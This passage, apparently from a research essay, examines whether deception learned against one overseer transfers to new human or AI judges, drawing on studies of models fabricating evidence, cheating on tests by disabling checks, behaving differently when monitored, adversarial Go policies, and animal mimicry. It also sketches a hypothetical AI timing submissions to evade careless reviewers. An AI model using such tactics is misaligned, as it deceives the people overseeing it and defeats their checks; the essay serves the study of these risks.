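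This is a fairly strict test of transfer, because the verifier's training used an answer key rather than people's verdicts on the solutions. But the measurement is weak. Kirchner and colleagues say the result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and that people still judged a comparatively high share of these solutions correctly.

The experiment also differs from ordinary training because the researchers rewarded the prover for being wrong. It can show that errors which get past a model are harder for people to spot, but not that a policy would learn to make such errors by itself. Because each round used a new verifier, later solutions had to fool one that had already seen earlier tricks. The result therefore resembles the finding that jailbreaks from strict models transfer better.

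### People checking answers and programs

Wen and colleagues trained small language models in three settings and had people judge the results. They did not reward the models for being wrong. In two of the settings, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for it. In the third, it wrote a short program.

| Training reward | Time per answer | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
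|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Whether the program passes two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first setting, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

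The rise doesn't seem to come from careless checking. People used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the model's further training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and his co-authors rewarded a policy for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so further training alone wasn't enough to produce the effect.

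After training, the policy's arguments about stories were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the policy made up economic statistics, and the person checking the answer cited them as a reason to agree. The original model had also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer.

The programming result is relevant to whether a new overseer is safer if it can run the code, because these people could run the programs and write their own tests. Wrong programs from the trained policy could still pass all of the three to five tests a person wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained policy also wrote programs that were harder to read, which left people more dependent on testing.

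The new overseers had access to better evidence than a description of the code, but they collected evidence much like that used in training. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers chose the training reward to imitate this, and its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. A policy that learned to pass the simplest tests was therefore learning to pass the kind people would write.

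### The dispute over the shortened stories

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work examined its code in 2025 and found serious problems with the story experiments. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

The policy had a similar problem, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred words. A language model compared the full and shortened stories and judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered with confidence. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so arguing better was almost the only way left to earn more reward.

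The researchers then repaired the set-up for the second reward model in the table. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, had the policy reason before it answered, and replaced the original language model with a newer one. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly. They tested the repair only in this one simulated setting and didn't repeat the human study.

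A further run separated some of the changes by keeping the new model and prompts but going back to shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the researchers no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. They concluded that the original finding was fragile. However, their definition is too narrow for the question of deception. It would exclude Zhou's policy in the self-play experiment, which became far more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat.

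Wen and his co-authors replied that flawed reward models were part of the design. Real people can't check a long text in a few minutes, and they withheld the story to imitate this. They said that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that how far the behaviour was unintended is debatable.

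Both sides have a point, but they address different questions. The re-examination greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training with human feedback produces misleading answers. A competent developer would give the policy the text that the questions are about, and a policy that can find the right answer is less likely to learn persuasion.

The reward model had only the argument and not the story, but this does less damage to the evidence for transfer. Training pushed the policy towards arguments that convinced a model, and people then accepted more of its wrong answers. How the policy came to depend on persuasion doesn't change that result. The missing story even helps to explain it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a person with three minutes also had to rely heavily on the argument.

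The programming experiment is less affected. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the researchers who found these faults said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults accounted for most of the effect.

### Persuasion that helps people

Training a model to persuade other models doesn't always make people worse judges. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others, in which training models only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models judge answers about stories. In each debate, two models argued for opposite answers, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

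Wen and his co-authors trained their first reward model on people's verdicts from that same study. But that model had no opposing argument and no tool to check quotations, and the policy learned to invent evidence. The contrast suggests that what a policy learns from a simulated listener depends a good deal on what the listener can check. If training doesn't penalize false quotations, the policy may well keep using them with people.

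The two studies differ in other ways, including their models and training methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would train one policy on a simulated listener that can check quotations and another on a listener that can't. People would then judge both policies' wrong answers under the same conditions.

### How much depends on time pressure

Most of the results showing that these attacks also mislead people come from participants who were short of time, and in most cases the researchers had also made the source model resemble people in some way.

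| Experiment | How the source resembled people | Time people had |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | A blurring filter imitated the eye | About 0.07 seconds |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | One of the networks relied more on shape | No limit |
| Gaziv and colleagues | The classifier resisted small changes, as people do | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A small model stood in for a person with limited ability | Limited (45 seconds in a related test) |
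| Wen and colleagues, stories | The reward models learned from people's judgements | 3 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | The reward imitated the tests people write | 10 minutes |

Because of this resemblance, people are only partly new as overseers, as in Wen's experiments. In Gaziv's study, an attack on an ordinary image classifier, which lacked this resemblance, had almost no effect on people. A policy trained against an AI judge that scores outputs in unusual ways might likewise learn tricks that people would recognize immediately.

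Time pressure makes people rely on how an answer looks. The only experiment without a time limit found shifts of a few percentage points, but it also used some of the smallest changes, so the lack of a time limit may not be the only reason the shifts were small. Some evidence suggests that more time would help with the stories. The answer key came from people who read them without a time limit, so the questions were within human ability. When the judge in Zhou's experiments had to find its own answer first, it rejected nearly all the wrong answers that had previously fooled it. People given 15 minutes to read the story might do much the same, but the story experiment didn't include such a group.

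More time would help less if people spent it on the same kind of check. The programmers used most of their ten minutes and failed because their tests were simple. Another ten minutes of simple tests might not have found the fault. People checking tasks they can't solve at all would be in the same position as a judge whose own solution is wrong.

These time limits are also not unusually strict. Wen et al. note that the ratings companies use to train and compare models often come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on each one.

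## How a learned policy differs from a fixed adversarial input

An altered photograph is finished before the target model sees it, while a trained policy keeps writing new answers and may change them depending on who will read them. Premise 4 treats the two as relevantly alike. The board game Go provides an intermediate case. Researchers have trained a policy that responds to its opponent's moves, but the opponents it trained against didn't learn from the games.

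### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They compete to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then improves on both by searching through possible continuations.

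*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, moving on to stronger versions as the adversary improved. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to simulate KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's parameters.

The first adversary claimed one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo judged that it had already won, so it passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. *Pass attack*, a page on the research team's website, explains that under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, it got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but only 15% when KataGo examined eight positions per move. Simulating KataGo more exactly raised the adversary's win rate in that setting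 to 88%, but it fell to 8% when KataGo examined 16 positions per move.

Wang et al. then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the first adversary lost all 1,600 games. They trained another adversary against this protected version. The new adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture it. This "cyclic" strategy also worked on KataGo without the rule. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for KataGo to outplay any person. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

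For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This fits the functional definition of deception fairly well, because the adversary learned its moves from wins that depended on KataGo's misjudgement.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, also on the team's website, a team member who was a novice at Go beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. The adversary was simulating him as if he were KataGo, which probably hurt its play, but the team expected it to lose even with an accurate simulation.

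### What carried over to other programs

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

An experienced Go player explained the low rates in a discussion of the blog post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. In this player's view, all the current neural-network programs badly misjudge the same final positions, but they differ in which move they choose when several are about equally good. The adversary had memorised the moves KataGo tends to play, so it left openings that KataGo never used. Another program might play into one of these openings by chance and stop the attack without having detected it.

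If this is right, the adversary's chance of winning is roughly

chance of setting up the position × chance that the program then misjudges it

Suppose, as a made-up example, that both programs misjudge the position 90% of the time, but the adversary sets it up in every game against KataGo and in only 5% of its games against Leela Zero. Its win rates would be 90% and 4.5%, even though the two programs are equally vulnerable to the position. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't prove that the weakness is rare.

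People have copied the method with much more success. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In the remaining game he captured the ring but lost on points. He also used the method against Leela Zero and won six of nine games. Other players have since used it on several more programs, including ELF OpenGo.

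Pelrine's success depended on both the weakness and his own skill. Experts who play normally almost never beat these programs, and the adversary, which exploited the weakness but had little skill, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. The results are only roughly comparable, because Leela Zero searched less in Pelrine's nine games than against the adversary, but he also beat it in a game where it searched more.

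The general strategy of luring the program into forming a ring and then surrounding it carried over to other programs, but the specific move sequences that worked on KataGo mostly didn't. The passing trick was even more fragile, because it failed on KataGo itself once KataGo looked a little way ahead. Similarly, a policy trained against one judge could learn a trick that works only when the judge decides hastily, or one that still works when the judge thinks carefully.

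### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the cyclic strategy to its training in December 2022. These positions made up only 0.08% of its practice games at first, yet the original adversary won none of 50 games against one later version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version, even though KataGo was searching much more.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. For one, they alternately trained the adversary and KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how often the adversaries won. The amount of search KataGo and the new program used varied between tests, so only large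 differences in win rate matter.

| Defence | Original adversary | Adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 90% |
| A transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attacks were mostly variants of the cyclic strategy, with a different shape inside the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo on some of them didn't protect it from the rest. Tseng and colleagues also found one attack of a different kind, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a supposedly dead group comes back to life.

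The 2.5% in the last row is transfer in the strict sense, because the original adversary was trained without the transformer program. Like KataGo, the transformer program learned only from games against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kind of training causes the shared weakness. Attacks on image classifiers also transferred well between different designs trained in the same way. A developer who replaces a judge with one of a different design but similar training may therefore gain little.

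A test on recorded games can make a defence look better than it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining a transformer with the older design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%, measured on 24 existing games played by the cyclic adversary. A recording can't adapt to a new opponent, so the result shows resistance to a fixed attack, which Tseng's defences also had.

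### Shared weakness or general skill

Deception may work on a new overseer because that overseer shares a weakness with the training overseer, so the same trick works on both. It may also work because the deceiver has a general skill at working out what an overseer will accept. Adversarial examples model only the shared weakness, since an altered image has no such skill.

The two explanations lead to different predictions, which the table compares with what happened in Go.

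| What to measure | If overseers share a weakness | If the deceiver has a general skill | The cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success as overseers become less alike | Falls | Holds up better | Fell from 97% to 6.1% and 3.5% |
| Feedback from the new overseer, or a description of it | Unnecessary | Raises success | Had neither, and won a few games |
| Method used on a new overseer | The same trick | Changes to suit the overseer | The same trick |
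| After the overseer learns to catch the trick | Success stops until further training | The deceiver finds another trick by itself | Won 0 of 50 games until further training |
| Ability at related tasks | May be poor | Good | Lost to a novice |

On every row, the adversary looks like a case of shared weakness, as do most of the results with AI judges. Zhou's policies had no information about the new judges, and acceptance of wrong answers rose least for a judge from another developer.

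The predictions partly overlap. A skilled deceiver may also do worse against an unfamiliar overseer because it knows less about that overseer. A fixed habit can look like a skill if it exploits a trait nearly all overseers share, such as trust in a clear explanation.

Giving the policy a false description of the new overseer would separate the explanations better. Suppose we tell the policy that judge B grades mostly on style, when B actually checks the arithmetic. If the policy relies on a fixed trick, the description should make no difference. If it adapts to its overseer, the false description should mislead it, and B should accept fewer of its wrong answers than if the description were accurate. The Go adversary was in a similar position because it kept simulating KataGo while playing other programs, which may have lowered its win rate too.

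### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

The best evidence for a general skill comes from models that learn to cheat on one task and then misbehave on others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and others. It reports that the earlier paper found that after learning to exploit its reward in one setting, a model can go on to more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing to comply while monitored and pursuing other aims when unobserved. This example is especially relevant because the model's behaviour depends on whether an overseer is present.

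Beigi and his co-authors trained a model to exploit the reward for programming tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs straight into a program instead of solving the problem. They then measured its sycophancy, here meaning how often it gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the model had received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of cheating on programming tasks, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

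There is no control model rewarded for honest solutions to compare these figures with, so further training of any kind could explain some of the change. The model also received a bonus for escaping the Auditor, a detector that was learning to recognise its exploits. Training therefore rewarded evasion as well as cheating, and either could have affected the model's sycophancy.

Another of their results makes a single shared weakness less likely. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting answers that exploited a preference for length, and vice versa. These Auditors scored 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved programming. Cheating on programming tasks thus looked quite different from the other two behaviours inside the reward model, yet it spread to other tasks more strongly than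 they did. This suggests that what spread was probably broader than one exploitable pattern.

Not every model learns to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a program that tested the answer in another. The models could edit both files, so they could solve the puzzle or tamper with it. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took the other models and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, followed by reinforcement learning. After that, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. *Countdown-Code* reports that the cheating also spread to ordinary programming tests.

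On the original puzzles, each closely examined model had one main trick. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's cheating disabled the test, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B always changed the target number to one it could reach. A new overseer that restored the original test file would catch the first model but miss the second, because the target number is in a different file. These tricks look more like two fixed habits than a general skill, although a model with a general skill for cheating might also keep using one trick as long as it worked.

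A learned policy can also spread to new tasks without fooling new overseers. For example, a model that learns to cheat at programming may become sycophantic in conversation, but a second judge may still reject every sycophantic answer. In both experiments, the researchers could measure cheating on programming tasks because another language model recognised it. That model was a new overseer, so the cheating it counted had failed to fool a new overseer. Measuring transfer to new overseers would require a before-and-after test with new judges.

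### Deception from ordinary problem-solving

Some alignment researchers expect capable systems to become deceptive through general problem-solving, even after training against deception. They argue that misleading an overseer is often a useful way to finish a task, and training a system to avoid thoughts that look deceptive doesn't change that. A capable system also has many general methods, such as breaking a problem into parts or restating it in simpler terms, which developers can't train away without making the system much less useful. Some new combination of these methods may lead to a deceptive plan by a route that the training never covered.

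In a hypothetical case, an AI system sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and people review the longer ones, which causes delays. Training has stopped the system from thinking about avoiding review, so it treats the delays as an unexplained technical problem. It restates the problem as an abstract puzzle about networks and waiting times, where that restriction doesn't apply. The solution is to send the long instructions on a certain weekday after a dozen short ones, which happens to be when the reviewers are least careful. No single step looks deceptive, and each method is useful for honest work.

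The story is invented, so it shows that such a failure is conceivable but not how likely it is. The system in it learned from earlier delays when to send instructions, and those delays resulted from its reviewers' decisions. Those decisions helped to shape its behaviour, so the reviewers aren't new overseers under the strict definition. A system facing unfamiliar reviewers would need to learn about them some other way, perhaps from general knowledge of how people check documents.

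Critics of the argument point out that a system could apply the same intelligence to being honest. If it treated its overseer's false beliefs as a bad outcome, it could check whether its plans might mislead people and revise the plans that would, as it would with any other unwanted side effect. Supporters reply that training is more likely to produce a reflex against deceiving than a goal like this. A system pursuing some other goal may then treat the reflex as an obstacle to work around.

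Supporters and critics also disagree about how hard honesty is to teach. Supporters say that nobody can define deception precisely, so training examples will leave gaps. Critics answer that nobody can define poetry either, and language models learned to write it. Supporters respond that a mistake about what counts as deception may be serious, unlike a harmless mistake about what counts as a poem. That is a good reason to worry about the gaps, but it doesn't show that a capable system will usually find them. The examples of cheating that spreads give the argument some support, since they show that training on one task can change behaviour on others, but they don't show a system inventing a new deception for an overseer it has never met.

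### Overseers that respond

Wang and colleagues assumed that the program under attack never changes, like an image classifier with frozen parameters. But overseers can ask questions, look for outside evidence, remember past cases and learn from them.

Unlike a fixed adversarial input, a learned policy has to produce new text when an overseer questions it. If the policy has learned only a fixed habit, an unexpected question may make the deception fail even when the overseer suspects nothing, much as Leela Zero could spoil the adversary's plan by playing an unfamiliar move. A policy with a general skill would be harder to catch this way. Questioning may also help such a policy deceive, because it could learn from the questions what the overseer cares about.

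Outside evidence works against both kinds of deceiver if the policy can't influence it. In the puzzle with two files, an overseer that kept its own copy of the original target number and test could expose both models' tricks. A judge that commits to its own answer first has a similar advantage when it can solve the problem. But thinking longer with the same blind spot may not be enough. KataGo lost most of its games even when it examined ten million positions per move.

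An overseer's memory matters because a policy may repeat a trick many times. Suppose an overseer has a 95% chance of missing a trick each time it appears. If it judges every answer afresh, it will keep accepting about 95 of every 100 such answers. If it remembers the trick after noticing it once and rejects it from then on, the trick will succeed an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 times, assuming the chances of noticing are independent. The overseer can also recheck the answers it accepted earlier. Memory doesn't help if the overseer can never see the flaw.

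Retraining is more powerful, but its value depends on whether the policy can keep learning. In Go, training against a fixed adversary was effective and took little computing power, and across the nine rounds the attacks used 18 times as much as the defence. A deployed policy that no longer learns is like that fixed adversary, so a developer who discovers its trick can probably teach an overseer to catch it. If the policy then trains against the improved overseer, it may find a variant of the trick, as the Go adversaries did. Tseng et al. suggest defences that update while an adversary is searching for a weakness.

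The Auditor in Beigi's experiment learned in roughly this way, updating whenever too many of the model's exploits got past it and keeping a store of old exploits so that it wouldn't forget them. The researchers then froze the Auditor and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they trained another policy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of cheating on programming tasks was 18.4%, compared with 56.9% after ordinary training and 32.3% after retraining the reward model once on the same exploits. The researchers say the Auditor did better because it monitored answers throughout training. But it was no longer learning by then, so its advantage may have come from its access to the reward model's internal activity, which holds more information than a single score.

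People can also correct an AI overseer during training. In the discussion of the Go results, one commenter argued that this makes the problem mostly one of cost. Whenever a policy learns to exploit a reward model, people label the bad answers, the reward model learns from the labels, and training continues. Adam Gleave, who managed the Go project, largely agreed for ordinary training with human feedback, though he thought the amount of feedback needed could become very large. He was more worried about tasks too complex for people to judge. On those tasks, people may be unable to tell which of the answers the reward model scored highly are wrong, so they can't correct it.

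## Mimicry in plants and animals as another model

An organism can evolve to deceive an animal without understanding it. If an orchid's scent attracts male wasps that carry its pollen to other orchids, the orchid leaves more offspring and the scent becomes more common. Training on a judge's approval works similarly, with the judge's acceptance in place of pollination and a learned policy in place of an inherited trait. Biologists call the animal that responds to a signal the receiver, and have studied which deceptions work on more than one receiver.

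In some respects, mimicry resembles a trained policy more closely than an altered photograph does. Selection works from outcomes alone, nothing limits how far a mimic may change, and an inherited trait goes on producing new flowers or eggs. Mimicry also fits the functional definition of deception if the trait persists because it misleads. Resemblance alone doesn't show this, because any two species are similar in some trait, as Grim (2013) points out in *Mimicry, Signalling and Co-Evolution*.

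### Orchids and cuckoos that specialise

Sexually deceptive orchids copy the scent of a female insect, and males pollinate the flower when they try to mate with it. Insect sex pheromones are highly specific, so these orchids often have a single pollinator species, according to *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida*.

Counting pollinators can understate how many species an orchid deceives. *Telipogon peruvianus (Orchidaceae) Flowers Elicit Pre-Mating Behaviour in Eudejeania (Tachinidae) Males* reports that one orchid attracted three species of fly but only one pollinated it, partly because the orchid's pollen packet has to fit the fly's leg. Geography can also limit which species pollinate an orchid. *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation* describes two Australian orchids that use the same scent compound but rely on different wasps.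 The orchids mostly grow in different places, so the scent may attract both wasps, and each orchid may be pollinated by whichever lives nearby.

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and a host that doesn't reject the egg raises the chick. Common cuckoos belong to races that specialise in different hosts, and many of these races lay eggs that resemble their host's. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, put painted resin eggs in reed warbler nests in an English fen. The table shows how many of these eggs the warblers rejected.

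| Cuckoo race that the painted egg imitated | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler race | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Redstart race | 18 of 26 (69%) | 14 of 57 (25%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Pied wagtail race | 13 of 16 (81%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

In the 1980s, reed warblers usually rejected eggs suited to another host. By 2012 they accepted about four in five of the same kinds of egg. Cuckoos had become rare in the meantime, and the share of warbler nests they used had fallen from 24% to 1%. A warbler that rejects eggs may throw out one of its own, so it does better to be less strict when cuckoos are scarce. Warblers also became stricter when they saw a cuckoo nearby. In 1985–86, they rejected 39% of well-matched eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, compared with 4% otherwise.

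A deception therefore looks narrower when the new receiver is more suspicious. Human overseers who rarely see bad work might likewise become less suspicious, and a trick that once failed on them could start to work.

### Food flowers and wasp stripes

Deception is common among orchids. *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species* reports that about 60% of deceptive orchids are food-deceptive and 38% are sexually deceptive. Most food-deceptive orchids look or smell like flowers that offer nectar or pollen, without copying any one species, and can attract many kinds of insect. The lady's slipper orchid shares more scent compounds with the rewarding flowers around it than those flowers share with one another. Similarly, an attack optimized against several source models relies more on what those models share.

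*Pollinator Behaviour on a Food-Deceptive Orchid Calypso bulbosa and Coflowering Species* notes that insects usually learn to avoid food-deceptive flowers after a few visits, so an orchid that can fool many species may not fool the same insect for long.

Many harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black markings of a wasp, which protects them from predators. Dittrich and colleagues (1993), in *Imperfect Mimicry*, tested how wasp-like these flies look to pigeons. Pigeons mostly eat seeds, so they probably did little to shape the flies' appearance. The researchers rewarded some pigeons for pecking at pictures of wasps and others for pecking at pictures of ordinary flies. They then showed both groups 11 species of hoverfly and used the rate of pecking to measure resemblance.

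The pigeons ranked the hoverflies in roughly the order people would, but they treated the two most common species as very wasp-like, although people find them poor copies. Small increases in similarity could also change the pigeons' response a great deal, as when an attack pushes an input across a classifier's decision boundary.

Cuthill and Bennett (1993), in *Mimicry and the eye of the beholder*, objected that colour slides made for human eyes don't show what birds see. Bain, Rashed and colleagues (2007), in *The key mimetic features of hoverflies through avian eyes*, replied that there was no evidence of important ultraviolet markings on hoverflies, and that later work with real specimens had largely confirmed the result.

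To work out which features the pigeons used, Bain and his co-authors also measured 17 features in the pictures and fitted a model that predicted the pecking. Pigeons rewarded for finding wasps seemed to rely mainly on stripes and coloured patches. Those rewarded for finding flies relied more on antenna length, head width and the way the abdomen joined the thorax. This indirect evidence suggests that members of one species can use different features to make the same distinction, depending on how they learned it. Changing a judge's instructions can likewise change which wrong answers it accepts.

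Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of different receivers in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They scanned real insects and printed a series of models that changed gradually from a fly to a wasp. Wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp were empty. The tits then distinguished even a model 75% of the way from fly to wasp from the full wasp, and left the full wasp dishes until last. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated a 50% wasp much like a full one, while jumping spiders did so only at 75%.

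A copy good enough for jumping spiders was good enough for mantises and crab spiders, but the reverse wasn't true. Jailbreaks showed the same asymmetry between strict and lenient models. The comparison with tits is less exact, because the tits had weeks of practice and lost little by choosing a wasp dish, whereas the researchers gave the mantises and spiders an unpleasant experience with the wasp design. The researchers also tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders.

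### Receivers with no history

A stricter test of transfer uses animals that have never encountered the deceiver. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes a 1935 experiment in which lab-reared birds readily attacked wasps, bees and the flies that resemble them. The flies' stripes protected them only after the birds had learned from an encounter with a wasp, and the birds then avoided even fairly crude copies. Some predators avoid stripes from birth, but Chittka and Osorio say such biases are usually weak and that learning easily overrides them.

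Common cuckoos look like sparrowhawks, which eat small birds. In *Cuckoo-hawk mimicry?* (2008), Davies and Welbergen placed mounted birds near feeders used by great tits and blue tits. Tits are unsuitable hosts, so cuckoos have no history of laying in their nests. Cuckoos alarmed the tits as much as hawks did, but doves and ducks did not alarm them. When the researchers hid the bars on the cuckoo's underside, the tits treated it like a dove. Adding bars to a dove caused little alarm, so the bars worked only in combination with other hawk-like features.

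This is one of the clearest natural cases of deception working on a new receiver. The tits are new to cuckoos, but their long history with hawks gives them the fear that the cuckoo's appearance triggers.

Some deceivers adjust to each receiver. The spotted predatory katydid, an Australian insect related to crickets, lures male cicadas by imitating the click of a receptive female. A female's click has to follow a particular part of the male's song, and the songs differ between species. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) reports that katydids placed most of their clicks correctly for 22 of 26 species. They also did this with recordings of foreign cicadas, mostly from New Zealand, that they could never have met.

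Marshall and Hill think the katydid follows a simple rule of clicking after any short sound that stops abruptly. This usually works because most of these songs cue the female with such a sound, so the katydid may not need to distinguish one species' song from another. With one New Zealand species, only 1 of 25 clicks was correctly placed. The recordings also show only that the katydid gave the right reply, not that the reply attracts foreign cicadas, since none were present.

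### Biases that existed before the signal

Biologists use the term sensory exploitation for signals that work because of a bias the receiver already had. The bias may come from how the receiver's senses work, or from a response that is useful elsewhere. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* gives this as one reason rough copies succeed. The tits' response to cuckoos fits this idea broadly, because their fear of hawks didn't evolve to deal with cuckoos.

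A bias common to many receivers is much like a shared feature. Tits respond to a hawk's shape and bars because these usually indicate a hawk, just as judges respond to clear working because it usually accompanies a right answer. In both cases, a deceiver can exploit a rule that is generally worth following.

The origin of the bias matters more in biology than in training, because a biologist has to ask whether the bias came before the signal or evolved with it. When a policy trains against a judge with fixed parameters, all of the judge's biases predate the policy's tricks.

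### One receiver or many

These cases suggest a testable idea, that deception tends to be broader when many receivers select for it than when only one does. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is a good example of the broad kind. *"Jack-of-all-trades" egg mimicry in the brood parasitic Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo?* (Feeney, Stoddard and colleagues, 2014) compared its eggs with those of 17 host species. The cuckoo's eggs all had much the same colour, somewhere between the colours of the hosts' eggs, with no separate type for each host.

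Feeney and colleagues expect such eggs where the hosts' own eggs are fairly similar and each female cuckoo uses several hosts. To see why, suppose a cuckoo uses two hosts equally, and each host accepts 90% of eggs that match its own colour, 70% of those one shade away, 20% of those two shades away and none four shades away.

| Difference between the two hosts' eggs | Cuckoo egg matches one host | Cuckoo egg is halfway between |
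|---|---|---|
| Two shades | 55% accepted on average | 70% |
| Four shades | 45% | 20% |

Selection favours the compromise egg in the first row and a specialist egg in the second. By the same reasoning, training on the average score of two judges should produce a trick that fools both only if they have similar weaknesses. Otherwise, the policy may do better by fooling one judge and ignoring the other.

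Breadth may result from weak defences as well as from the number of receivers. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* lists four hosts of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo that reject only 0% to 12.5% of eggs that don't look like their own. A compromise egg can therefore lower rejection by at most 12.5 percentage points, and the cuckoo's success with these hosts mostly isn't due to mimicry. Asian koels, which are also cuckoos, use hosts whose rejection rates differ much more. *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels* (Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier test with blue and brown model eggs, in which common mynas rejected none, house crows 9.1% and long-tailed shrikes 75%.

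Causation may also run from the kind of signal an orchid copies to the number of species it attracts. An orchid that copies a sex pheromone can attract only a few species because the pheromone is specific, while one that copies food flowers uses signals that many insects follow. In AI, an odd symbol that one judge happens to accept is more like the pheromone, and a clear explanation is more like the food signal.

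There are exceptions in both directions. Some food-deceptive orchids copy one particular flower. The cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk, whatever it first evolved for, fools tits, which cuckoos have no reason to deceive. Resembling more than one original doesn't necessarily help a mimic. Gilbert (2005), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, found it a promising explanation that hoverflies may look like imperfect mimics because they resemble several kinds of wasp at once. When Taylor and colleagues tested blends of two wasps, the blends got no more protection than equally good copies of one. All the birds in that test could meet both wasps, so blends might still help when different predators have learned to avoid different wasps.

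Researchers could test the idea more cleanly with AI judges than with cuckoos. They would train copies of the same policy against one, three or nine judges, with the same number of questions and updates for each copy, and measure how much the false-positive rates of new judges rose. They would also need to record how lenient each new judge was beforehand, and to compare groups of similar and dissimilar judges. Zhou's panel experiment is only weak evidence that training against more judges produces broader deception.

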